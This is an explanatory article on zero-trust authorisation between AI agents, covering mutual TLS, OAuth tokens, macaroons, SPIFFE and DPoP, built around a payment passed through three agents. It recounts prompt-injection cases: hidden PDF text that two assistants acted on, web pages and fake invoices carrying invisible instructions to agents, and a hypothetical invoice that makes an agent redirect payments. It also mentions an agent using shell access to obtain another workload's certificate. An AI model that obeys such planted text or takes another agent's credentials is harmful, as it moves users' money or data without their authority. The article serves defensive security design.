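# Zero trust between AI agents: mutual TLS, signed intent and re-checking the user's authorisation at every hop

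## What must be proved when one agent calls another

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools or other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the agent takes it, and the model reads the outcome and plans again. The model only plans. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns its output into real actions, such as a database query or a bank transfer, and feeds the results back to it.

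Agents also call each other. An assistant may hand part of a person's request to a more specialised agent, which may hand part of it on again. Each call in this chain, whether to another agent or to a tool, is a hop. The agents work with the authority of the original user, the person whose request started the chain. This is delegation, which means giving another party permission to act for you, within stated limits, while it keeps its own identity. A secretary who signs a letter in her own name on the director's behalf is a delegate, but she would be impersonating him if she copied his signature onto the same letter.

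Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that the party choosing an action, the user who wanted it, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different entities. The service at the last hop therefore has to work out, from what the caller sends, whose authority the caller is using and for what task. Mistakes in working this out have real-world effects. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

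### A payment through three agents

Maya works in a company's accounts department and may approve payments up to $5,000. She asks her assistant, agent A, to pay the supplier Orbis $420 for invoice 881. A calls B, an agent that reads invoices and prepares payments. B calls C, the payment agent, which moves the money. C serves everyone in the company, including people who may approve far larger sums than Maya, so it can pay up to $50,000. For now, suppose the company runs all three agents on its own network.

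C receives a request from B to pay Orbis $420, but C has no copy of what Maya typed. C should not approve the payment just because the request came from inside the company, since zero trust rules out trusting a request because of the network it came from. Nor should C approve it just because $420 is well within what C can pay. Relying on C's own limit invites the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority for a party who lacks that authority.

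### Zero trust

Organisations long defended their networks at the edge. A firewall kept outsiders out, but anyone logged in on the inside could reach many systems, so an attacker who got past the edge could move between machines with little resistance. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares this to an airport, where everyone at the boarding gates is trusted because they have passed one security checkpoint. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the case against trusting anything because of its network location. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name "zero trust".

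Rose and colleagues, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define zero trust as a collection of ideas "designed to minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owners regard as already compromised. Least privilege means that each party gets only the permissions its task needs. Under this definition, a request from inside the company has to meet the same requirements as one from the open internet. The system also decides each request separately, so a successful login is not enough to authorise later requests.

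In their design, a policy decision point decides whether to allow access, and a policy enforcement point carries out that decision by opening or closing the path to the resource. For agents, an enforcement point is ordinary software outside the model that allows or refuses each action. Rose and colleagues want the enforcement point as close to the resource as possible, because it cannot apply policy to what happens beyond it. In Maya's company, that would mean a check at C's connection to the bank. A check at the edge of the network would miss everything that B sends to C.

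Their detailed rules are a little looser than the definition. They grant access per session and allow trust to have been evaluated "sometime recently" instead of directly before the transaction. This probably adds little risk when the requester is an employee opening files. But an agent can read a hostile document between two calls a second apart, and its second request may then have nothing to do with its first.

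### Signatures, tokens and the servers that issue them

Deciding a request requires both authentication, which establishes who or what is making the request, and authorisation, which determines whether the rules allow the requested action. Surapani and colleagues stress that authentication is necessary but not sufficient. For example, C may know for certain that B is calling and still not know whether B may make this payment for Maya.

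Most of the evidence that programs exchange for either purpose rests on digital signatures. The signer has two mathematically linked large numbers, called keys, and keeps the private key secret but can give the public key to anyone. In most schemes, the signer's software reduces the message to a short digest of fixed length, then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can check that they match. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, this gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody changed it afterwards.

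Mutual TLS and signed intent both depend on knowing who owns a public key. NIST observes in its 2023 Digital Signature Standard that anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. To address this, an authority that the checker already trusts can sign a certificate stating that a certain public key belongs to a certain owner. In mutual TLS, two programs show each other their certificates when they connect.

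A signature cannot prove that the signer had good reason to sign. If something has misled agent B's model, B's signature on the resulting request still verifies.

A common container for signed statements is the JSON Web Token, or JWT, which Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, specify. In its signed form it has three parts, separated by full stops: a header that names the signing algorithm, a set of claims, and the signature. A claim is a piece of information about a subject, written as a name and a value. The encoding makes the text safe to send over the web and hides nothing, so anyone who gets hold of a signed token can read it unless someone has also encrypted it. A token for Maya's payment might carry these claims:

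```
{
  "iss": "company-auth",
  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "payment-agent-C",
  "exp": 1796475600,
  "jti": "7f3a91"
}
```

Here "iss" is the issuer and "sub" is the subject, the person the token is about. The "aud" claim names the intended audience, and any other recipient must reject the token. The "exp" claim gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 13:00 UTC on 5 December 2026. The "jti" claim is a unique serial number that lets C detect when someone presents the same token twice.

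All five claims are optional in the standard, so C's designers have to decide which to require. The standard also permits unsigned tokens when something else protects their contents, and C should refuse any unsigned token that lacks such protection. Jones and colleagues add that, in every use of the format, nobody should rely on a token's contents in a trust decision unless cryptography secures them and ties them to the context of that decision. This typically means checking that the issuer controls the signing key.

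The sample token could pass every one of these checks and C would still learn nothing from it about Orbis, $420 or invoice 881.

The issuer in the example is an authorisation server, the service that issues access tokens and sets their limits. An access token is a piece of data, usually signed, that a caller presents to show what it may do. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on another site. If she gave the printing service her password, it could reach everything in her account until she changed the password. With OAuth, she logs in at an authorisation server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there. The server issues the printing service a token of limited scope and lifetime. The printing service presents the token to the photo site, which checks it before releasing the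 photos. The printing service never sees her password. A successor, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), was still a draft in September 2026.

In its August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, NIST says that people commonly give agents their own personal and work credentials, and that the records then don't show whether the person or the agent acted. OAuth was meant to end this habit, but people who use agents are returning to it. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates it. It also warns about bearer tokens, which are access tokens that work for whoever holds them. If B leaks one into a log file, anyone who reads the log can use it.

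### Text that a model takes as an order

A prompt injection is text, in material an agent reads, that the agent's model treats as an instruction. In *Explaining prompt injection*, Rijo (2026) attributes this weakness to the fact that a language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens (fragments of text, not access tokens), with nothing in the sequence to mark which parts are the developer's instructions and which are data.

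*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless demonstration. Howard helped prepare two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page, but one PDF also contained a sixth problem, invisible to human readers but available to software that extracts the text. The experimenters asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, for complete worked answers. Both noticed something odd about the document and still solved the hidden problem. A test of one document and two assistants can't establish how often models act on hidden text, but it does show that a model may do so even after noticing something odd.

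Attackers are trying the same thing with money. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A case from October 2026 is closer to Maya's. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes an email campaign that another security firm, Sublime Security, observed. The emails carried fake invoices for around $88,000, pretended to come from founders or chief executives of the target company, and mostly went to financial controllers. Besides this ordinary invoice fraud, they contained instructions for any agent that might read them, written in white one-pixel type and in a block of Unicode characters that a human reader would not see. These messages prove the intent, but they do not show how many agents, if any, acted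 on them.

### Four questions for the payment agent

Now put such text in the invoice that B opens for Maya. It asks for the money to go to a different account. In one version it asks for $9,000 and in another for $4,800. B's model takes the text as an instruction, and B sends C a payment request to match. Before C pays anyone, there are four things to establish:

1. Which program is calling?
2. For whom is it calling?
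3. May that person do this?
4. Did that person ask for it?

| Question | $420 to Orbis | $9,000 to another account | $4,800 to another account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which program? | B | B | B |
| For whom? | Maya | Maya | Maya |
| May she? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did she ask? | Yes | No | No |

The first two answers are true and the same in every column. B is making the call as part of a job that Maya started, and nobody has stolen B's keys or forged Maya's name.

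The $9,000 request fails the third question because Maya may approve no more than $5,000. The payment is within C's own limit of $50,000, so C will catch the problem only if it learns that the request is on Maya's behalf and compares the amount with her limit.

The $4,800 request passes the third question and fails only the fourth. Maya may approve a payment of that size, and her limit doesn't restrict the payee. The company could tighten the rule, say by allowing payments only to accounts on an approved list, and this request would then fail the third question too. But an attacker who knew of the list could ask for something else that the rules permit, such as a second payment to a supplier already on it. However tight the rules are, they permit much more than Maya wants done on a given afternoon.

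C could ask Maya the fourth question every time. NIST's blog post cautions against relying on this too heavily, because people who constantly see approval requests learn to click "allow" without reading, much as some victims of login fraud eventually approve one of many repeated prompts. Alternatively, a record of her request could travel with the work in a form that B cannot rewrite, which is the idea behind the intent capsule.

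Surapani and colleagues distinguish the path that authority takes through a system from the path that information takes, which helps show why the fourth question is separate. In both fraudulent requests, authority runs from Maya to A, then to B and C, but the information came from the invoice, which has no authority to order a payment. They therefore class prompt injection as a way around authorisation, and want the decision at the moment of the call to take both paths into account.

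NIST treated much of this as unsettled in 2026. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how an agent might prove its authority to perform a specific action and convey the intent of its actions, and how to handle delegation when it acts "on behalf of" someone. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Booth and colleagues' proposed project would start with agents inside an enterprise, as in Maya's company, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

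## The confused deputy and capability tokens, 1988 to 2014

The danger that C will use its own $50,000 authority on Maya's behalf is older than the web. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a failure from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

### Hardy's compiler

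Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A customer who had learned this name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open (SYSX)BILL for writing. The compiler had the licence, so the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

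Checking the compiler's identity more carefully would not have helped, because the caller was the compiler and it had permission to write in SYSX. The rules did not depend on who had chosen the file.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse any file outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reason to send output elsewhere. It could refuse files in SYSX, but some people with legitimate access to that directory might want their output there. If it refused only (SYSX)BILL, someone would have to change the compiler every time a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff granted the licence, and to foresee the problem they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

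According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and no way to specify which it meant to use for a particular write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose. A request to open (SYSX)BILL on the customer's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also had permissions for things other than files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

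When B asks C for $9,000, C is in the same position as the compiler, because the bank connection checks only C's own limit. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack formally, using a set R of permitted (party, resource) pairs. The attack occurs when an agent acts on a target for a user and R contains (agent, target) but not (user, target).

### Access-control lists and capabilities

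The permissions in Hardy's story fit in a small table:

| | Customer's own file | (SYSX)STAT | (SYSX)BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | write | none | none |
| Compiler, run by that customer | write | write | write |

An access-control list is one column of such a table. It lists everyone who may use a file, and the system stores it with that file. A capability system divides the table by rows, so each party holds a capability for each thing it may use. The entries are the same either way, which led many people to think the two designs were equivalent.

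*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access-control lists and capabilities are not equivalent. Under access-control lists, a program refers to a file separately, usually by a name that carries no permission. A capability is both the reference to the file and the permission to use it. The paper uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. When a Unix program opens a file, for example, it gives a name but presents no credential. The compiler's licence was ambient in this sense because it applied to every write the compiler made, including the one whose target the customer had chosen.

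Hardy's solution was to give the compiler a capability for the statistics file and have the customer supply another for the debugging output. The compiler uses each capability for its intended purpose, and nobody has to inspect file names. A customer who has no capability for (SYSX)BILL cannot supply one, even if they know the file's name.

For the payment, this means Maya's authority has to travel with her request. A, B and C would pass along a token for her right to approve up to $5,000, and C would present it at the bank connection, where a request for $9,000 would fail. This works only if C has no standing $50,000 login, or never uses it for Maya's requests. Miller and colleagues warn that a program that tries all its tokens until one works can still become a confused deputy. In their view, removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid the problem but doesn't guarantee that a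 program will.

### Macaroons

Inside one computer, the operating system can keep capabilities where no program can alter them, but between services, authority has to travel as data, which anyone can copy and edit. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed a token whose holder can add restrictions without contacting the issuer but cannot remove any. Narrowing authority as it is passed along, with no way to widen it again, is called attenuation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to chains of agents.

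Macaroons use HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short value of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly compute the value for a message without the key, or work out the key from the value. Unlike the digital signatures in the previous section, HMAC has no public key, so the same secret key both creates and checks the value.

The service that will eventually receive the token chooses a secret root key k and an identifier, id, from which it can find k again. Each restriction is a caveat, a condition that must hold for the request. The signatures form a chain:

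```
sig0   = HMAC(k, id)
sig(i) = HMAC(sig(i-1), caveat i)
```

The macaroon consists of the identifier, the caveats in order, and only the last signature.

Suppose that a payment service, ordinary software at C's connection to the bank, holds k and has recorded the identifier "maya-17" as a right to approve up to $5,000. Maya's assistant, A, holds the identifier and sig0. When she asks for the Orbis payment, A's harness adds two caveats, before B has opened the invoice:

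```
sig0 = HMAC(k,    "maya-17")
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "payee = Orbis")
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "amount <= 420 USD")
```

A sends B the identifier, the two caveats and sig2. B forwards them to C, which presents them with the payment request. The payment service looks up k, repeats the three steps and compares its result with sig2. If they match, it checks each caveat against the request. The $420 payment to Orbis passes. The $9,000 payment to another account fails both caveats. The $4,800 payment also fails both, although Maya's general limit would have allowed it. A narrow enough capability can therefore help establish whether Maya asked for a payment, as long as the caveats match what she asked for.

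B can narrow the token further by using sig2 as the next key. To add an expiry time, B computes HMAC(sig2, "time < 13:00") and sends that value in place of sig2. B cannot remove the limit on the amount, because it would need sig1, which it cannot get from sig2 without reversing HMAC. B cannot edit a caveat either, because the payment service would compute a different final value.

This protection has gaps. A still holds sig0, so anyone who takes over A can make a new token for $5,000 to any payee. The service also checks caveats against one request at a time. If C presents the same token twice, both payments satisfy the caveats, and Orbis gets $840 unless the service records which tokens it has already honoured.

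The chain starts from the root key k, so only a party that has k can recompute it. Birgisson and colleagues call this an important disadvantage, because anyone with k can also write any macaroon they like. B cannot tell whether the token it received is genuine, and a second payment service could check Maya's token only if it could also forge one. Public-key versions remove the problem. Birgisson and colleagues sketch one, and later designs such as Biscuit use public keys, but the paper prefers HMAC because it is faster. On their test server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, a signature with the public-key method RSA took 458, and generating a new RSA key pair took 54,000.

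A caveat can also require proof from somebody else, which Birgisson and colleagues call their main innovation. Say the company wants an approvals service to confirm the payment with Maya. A picks a fresh key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat. Only the approvals service can read the first copy, which comes with the condition it must check. A encrypts the other copy with the macaroon's current signature, which the payment service can recompute from k to decrypt it. If Maya confirms, the approvals service uses the fresh key as the root of a second, short-lived macaroon. C's software ties this macaroon cryptographically to the first, so that a dishonest recipient can't reuse Maya's confirmation elsewhere. C then presents both to the payment service, which checks the second in the same way as the first.

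Macaroons are still bearer tokens, but a thief who stole Maya's could use it only to pay Orbis $420. A further caveat can require a particular network address or proof that the caller holds a certain private key.

### Can anyone take a capability back?

A common objection to capabilities is that nobody can revoke them. An owner can delete a name from an access list, but seems to have no way to reach a capability that someone else already holds.

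The standard reply to the objection that capabilities cannot be revoked dates from a 1974 thesis by David Redell. Instead of giving Bob direct access to a resource, Alice gives him access to a forwarder, a small program that passes his messages on. To revoke his access, she tells the forwarder to stop. Bob still has his capability, but neither he nor anyone he shared it with can use it to reach the resource. Miller and colleagues consider the objection a myth for systems in which capabilities are references to running programs. They concede that it holds where capabilities are like keys, which people can copy and hand to anyone.

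A macaroon is much closer to a key. Lightning Labs, which uses macaroons in its payment software, says their main disadvantage is revocation, because deleting a root key invalidates every macaroon made from it. Birgisson and colleagues propose several remedies, including tokens that expire within seconds, caveats that require fresh proof from a revocation service, and lists of cancelled tokens.

The cloud company Fly.io has made the last of these work at scale, and describes its system in *Operationalizing Macaroons*, a post from March 2025. Each token starts with a random value. To cancel a token, Fly.io adds that value to a list, which also cancels every token derived from it. Servers around the world cache the tokens they have verified, so more than 98% of checks never reach the central database. The servers poll for cancellations and discard their caches if they lose contact for too long.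 Capabilities are thus revocable in practice, but somebody has to run a service that verifiers can reach, which gives up part of the independence that made the design attractive.

Revocation matters because an agent may resume work after the user has cancelled the task. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a monitor that checks every capability in the chain before allowing an action. The monitor stopped all five late actions, while a fixed list of approved destinations let all five through.

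### What changes when the deputy is a language model

Capabilities deal well with Hardy's case, where the attacker names a target and the deputy supplies the authority. They help much less when the deputy already holds the right capability and the attacker influences how it is used. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved this for a small programming language in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They call a program free of such attacks if, for every protected location, either the attacker cannot affect what ends up there or the attacker could have written it directly. One of their counterexamples is a trusted program that copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into one the attacker cannot. The attack succeeds even though the program uses only its own capability. They also found restrictions under which capabilities prevent all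 such attacks, but these make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

Now suppose A had sent B the $5,000 token without caveats. B's model reads the invoice, takes the payee and the $4,800 from the hidden text, and asks C to pay. The token is genuine and the amount is within its limit.

An ordinary program can avoid this kind of mistake if its programmer is careful. Hardy's compiler wrote statistics in one place in its code and debugging output in another, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A model reads Maya's request and the invoice as one stream of text before choosing its action, so the code has no separate places where a programmer could do the same. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C similarly argues that developers can fix a classical confused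 deputy, whereas language models are "inherently confusable". He wants designers to rely more on safeguards outside the model.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call, such as the payee or the amount, are authorised. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's normal code carried out a call that switched a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic calls the choice of tools "capability gating", but a payment tool that accepts any payee is ambient authority over every account the tool can reach, not a capability in Hardy's sense.

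Tran-Truong and colleagues show that narrow capabilities can prevent many data leaks, but not those that occur through actions the agent is allowed to take. Their monitor runs outside the model and checks who holds a capability, its purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, and where the data may go. Given injected instructions, two small open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and the monitor blocked every one. This is limited evidence, since each action broke a rule that the monitor exists to enforce. A longer test, in which one of the models could revise its plan after a refusal, is more informative. The monitor reduced the number of attacked tasks that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9. All 9 involved code reviews, where the agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read.

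They also prove that no monitor of this kind can close the gap. A monitor that ignores the content of messages must treat a harmless comment and a secret one alike when everything else about them is the same, so by permitting the harmless comment it also permits the secret one. Maya's payment has a similar gap if the bank allows a free-text reference. Neither caveat covers the reference line, so B could pay Orbis exactly $420 and put confidential company data there for Orbis to read.

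Protection also depends on how narrow the first grant is. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added a single unnecessary external destination to it, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor was unchanged. Maya's request made a narrow grant easy because she gave the payee and the amount. If she had asked A to pay whatever the company owes Orbis this month, A could not have set the amount before B read the invoices. The narrowest token A could have prepared in advance would have allowed up to $5,000 to go to Orbis, and a false invoice for $4,800 in Orbis's name would have been within that limit.

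## Mutual TLS and workload identity: proving which program is calling

Maya's macaroon limits a payment to $420 for Orbis, but any program that holds it can use it, so C cannot tell from it which program is calling. Many companies had the same problem inside their own networks in the 2010s, after they split large applications into small services that called each other. A service often recognised a caller by its network address or by a password that several programs shared. Addresses became unreliable identifiers once services started and stopped on different machines all day, and anyone who copied the password could use it.

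Companies began to give each service its own certificate and to use mutual TLS for internal connections, so that both ends had to prove their identity with a certificate. Programmers rarely had to build this into each service, because a service mesh such as Istio or Linkerd puts a small proxy beside each one, and the proxies set up the connections.

### The handshake between B and C

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. When someone visits a website, the browser checks the site's certificate, but the site does not normally ask for one in return. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the July 2026 edition of the standard, likewise requires authentication of the server and makes it optional for the client. In mutual TLS the server insists on it. When B connects to C, the two exchange these messages:

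1. B sends a ClientHello with a fresh random number, the encryption methods it supports and its half of a key exchange.
2. C answers with a ServerHello, which has its own random number and its own half. Each side combines the two halves into the same secret keys, which an eavesdropper cannot compute. Everything from here on is encrypted, but neither side knows yet who the other is.
3. C sends a CertificateRequest, which asks B for a certificate. It then sends its own Certificate, a CertificateVerify and a Finished message.
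4. B checks these and replies with its own Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished.

B proves its identity with CertificateVerify, a signature over a digest of the handshake so far, which only the holder of the private key matching B's certificate can make. The Certificate message alone is not proof, because anyone can hold a copy of the certificate. The digest covers random numbers from both sides, so a signature recorded from an earlier connection will not verify. Finished is an HMAC over the whole handshake, using a key derived from the new shared secret. It confirms that both sides saw the same messages and ties each identity to the keys that will encrypt the payment request.

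C now knows that whatever arrives on this connection comes from a holder of B's private key and that nobody has altered it on the way. This depends on choices that the standard leaves to C's operators. If B answers the request with an empty Certificate message, C may either end the connection or continue without knowing who is calling. The standard also leaves interpretation of the certificate to the application, so C needs its own rule about which names may ask for payments.

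To save time, a client that has connected before may send "early data" with its first message. Rescorla warns that TLS does not guarantee protection against an attacker replaying this data on another connection. If B sent the $420 order this way, C might receive it twice, so C should either refuse early data or detect repeated orders itself.

### How B gets a certificate without a password

B must prove its identity before it can get a certificate. If it used a stored password to do this, anyone who stole the password could get a certificate too.

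SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for identifying software without a stored password. It gives each workload (software running for a particular purpose) an identifier that looks like a web address. B's might be spiffe://company.example/accounts/agent-b. Here, company.example names the trust domain, the set of workloads whose identities can be verified with the same root keys. B proves its identifier with an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), usually an X.509 certificate, the format TLS uses. Under SPIFFE, software frequently replaces keys and certificates, so a stolen key soon becomes useless.

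The most widely used implementation is SPIRE, which graduated as a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in August 2022, according to KubeDojo's *Workload Identity with SPIFFE/SPIRE*. SPIRE issues identities by attestation, which means checking facts about a program with parties other than the program itself. An administrator first registers the properties that a process must have to count as B, such as the user account it runs under. SPIRE also needs a helper program on every machine. SPIRE's name for this helper is "agent", but it has nothing to do with language models. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the steps:

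1. The helper proves which machine it is on. In Amazon's cloud, for example, it sends the SPIRE server an identity document that Amazon issued for that machine, and the server checks the document with Amazon.
2. The server gives the helper a certificate of its own and the list of workloads registered for that machine. The helper obtains certificates for these workloads in advance and caches them.
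3. B starts and asks the helper for its identity through a local connection. It presents no password and need not even know its own name.
4. The helper gets B's process ID from the operating system and uses it to look up the process's properties, such as its user account and file path.
5. If these match the registration, the helper hands over B's certificate and private key.

B's identity therefore depends on what Amazon and the machine's operating system report. An attacker who controls the operating system can fake its reports and obtain any identity registered for that machine.

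The checks also don't cover what the program reads while it runs. According to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". SPIRE can check a digest of the packaged software B runs from, and so detect whether someone has swapped it. The digest doesn't cover the invoice that B's model reads an hour later, because the invoice is not part of that package.

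Many organisations lack even this. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% run their agents on shared API keys, which are fixed secrets that a program sends with each request. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, call such keys an antipattern because they usually last a long time, are hard to replace and do not identify who is using them.

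### A stolen token under RFC 8705 and DPoP

B may also need an access token to call C. Suppose an attacker on the company network finds this token in one of B's log files. A bearer token would work for the attacker, but a sender-constrained token works only for a caller that proves it holds a particular private key. OAuth has two standard ways to make sender-constrained tokens.

RFC 8705, from February 2020, uses the key that B already has for mutual TLS. When B requests the token over a mutual TLS connection, the authorisation server computes a hash of B's certificate and puts it in the token:

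```
{
  "aud": "payment-agent-C",
  "cnf": { "x5t#S256": "(hash of B's certificate)" }
}
```

C hashes the certificate it received in the handshake and compares the result with the hash in the token. If the attacker connects with their own certificate, the hashes differ. If they send a copy of B's certificate, they cannot produce the CertificateVerify signature, and the handshake fails before C looks at the token. This scheme adds some traffic because the hash covers one specific certificate, so B needs a new token for its new connections each time SPIRE replaces its certificate.

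DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which became RFC 9449 in September 2023, does not need client certificates. B generates a separate key pair, and the authorisation server puts a hash of the public key in the token. B then signs a proof for every request, a JWT containing the request's method and URL, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. C checks the proof against the key whose hash is in the token.

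The attacker who found only the token cannot sign a proof, so C refuses the request. If the log also contained a proof, C can still refuse it because it is too old or its serial number has appeared before. But a DPoP proof does not cover the request body, which contains the payee and the amount. Someone who intercepted a fresh proof before C received it could attach it to a different payment order.

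### Tying a token to one connection

Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) go further in *TLS-Session-Bound Access Tokens for OAuth 2.0*, proposing a token that works only on the TLS connection where B presents it. They worry that a prompt injection could make an agent leak its token through a tool call or a log. They argue that the agent may well leak its DPoP key too, because the key typically sits in the same process as the token.

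Their method uses an existing TLS feature, the exporter value, which both ends can derive from any handshake and which differs for every connection. B creates a JWT containing the exporter value, the time and a hash of the token, and signs it with the private key of its TLS certificate. C checks the signature against the certificate from the current handshake and compares the exporter value with the one it derived itself. An attacker who has copied both the token and the signed JWT fails these checks, because their own connection has a different certificate and a different exporter value.

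B can reuse the same proof for all its requests with that token on that connection. With three hops and 100 requests at each, DPoP needs 300 signatures, while session binding needs three if each hop uses one token and one connection.

The added security is clearer in comparison with DPoP than with RFC 8705, which already stops a thief who lacks B's private key. A thief who has the key can open a new connection, derive its exporter value and sign a valid proof, and Krishnan and colleagues list this among the remaining risks. They recommend keeping the key in a sidecar, a separate process next to the agent that handles its connections. This is sensible, but it would protect a token under RFC 8705 equally well. The gain is clearer at the authorisation server, which would demand a proof before exchanging a session-bound token for a new one, so a thief who could not use a stolen token could not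 exchange it either.

Krishnan and colleagues report one working implementation, at an organisation that has not published the code. The implementation rejected captured proofs when testers replayed them on another connection or from another machine.

In May 2026, participants in the OAuth working group of the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, responded warily to a question about adopting the proposal. Justin Richer asked whether it avoided the problems of Token Binding, a similar earlier scheme that never became widely used. Krishnan replied that Token Binding had needed a new TLS extension, whereas exporter values are already available in every compliant TLS implementation. A participant who signed as Watson raised the more basic objection that "TLS and HTTP don't line up". A client's web requests frequently move between TLS connections, and proxies often cannot pass exporter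 values on.

The draft applies only where the software checking the proof is itself an endpoint of the client's TLS connection, either in the service or in a sidecar next to it. If a distant proxy reported the exporter value, the token would be bound only to whatever value the proxy sent. The restriction avoids this weakness but rules out many ordinary company networks.

### What C learns about the two false payments

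Proxies limit mutual TLS itself in the same way. Suppose the company puts a gateway between B and C to spread the load. B's connection ends at the gateway, which opens another one to C, so C verifies the gateway's certificate instead of B's. The gateway can pass on B's name, but then C has to trust the gateway to identify B correctly.

B could instead sign each message, and the AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues describes two ways to do this. The signature stays valid through any number of gateways, but it is not tied to a connection. C therefore has to guard against someone capturing a signed message and sending it again, for example by checking its expiry time and serial number.

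Even without a gateway, each handshake covers only one hop. A connected to B and B connected to C in separate handshakes, and the second contains nothing that identifies A or Maya.

C may also be unable to verify that B is calling. If the company runs A and B in a single process, SPIRE cannot tell them apart because it identifies callers by process ID, so code belonging to either agent can obtain the same certificate. Kasselman and colleagues require every agent to have exactly one identifier, but this does little to distinguish agents unless each runs in its own process.

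Separate processes may not be enough, because if the registration for B lists only a user account, every program running under that account matches it. An agent that can run shell commands could then start a program that gets B's certificate from the helper. SPIFFE assumes workloads are isolated well enough that one cannot steal another's credentials, and leaves that isolation to whoever runs them.

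These checks can all work and still allow a fraudulent payment. Suppose B has its own process, its key is in a sidecar, no gateway interrupts the connection, and the token is bound to that connection. Hidden text in the invoice then leads B's model to request a $9,000 transfer to another account. B's harness passes the request to the sidecar, which sends it over B's connection with a valid proof. The request passes these checks because no key or token was stolen.

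| What the attacker has | Bearer token | RFC 8705 | DPoP | Session-bound token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's token | accepted | refused | refused | refused |
| B's token and the private key it is bound to, if any | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Influence over B's model, through the invoice | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |

The $4,800 request passes the same way. Mutual TLS proves only which program is calling, which is one of the four things C has to establish.

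Verifying which program is calling is still useful. If C accepts payment requests only from B, an attacker who has taken over another machine on the company network cannot order a payment directly. They have to go through B, and C's records will show B as the caller, which gives investigators a place to start.

### Do certificates suit agents that live for seconds?

An agent may start a sub-agent for one step of a task and discard it moments later. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) argues that issuing X.509 certificates takes too long for this, and that SPIRE requires too much dedicated infrastructure. It proposes that a short-lived sub-agent generate a key pair and use the public key as its identifier, with no registration. The agent that started it signs a statement of what the sub-agent may do. The paper accepts that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees for long-running services in a Kubernetes cluster,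 a group of machines that run packaged programs, and lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix as companies that use SPIFFE in production.

Kasselman and colleagues see agents as workloads like any other. In their view, short-lived certificates suit an environment where programs run only briefly, because software renews the certificates automatically and they expire before anyone needs to revoke them. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and the related WIMSE standards as the most mature option for authenticating agents. They cite the payments company Block, which uses both with OAuth in production.

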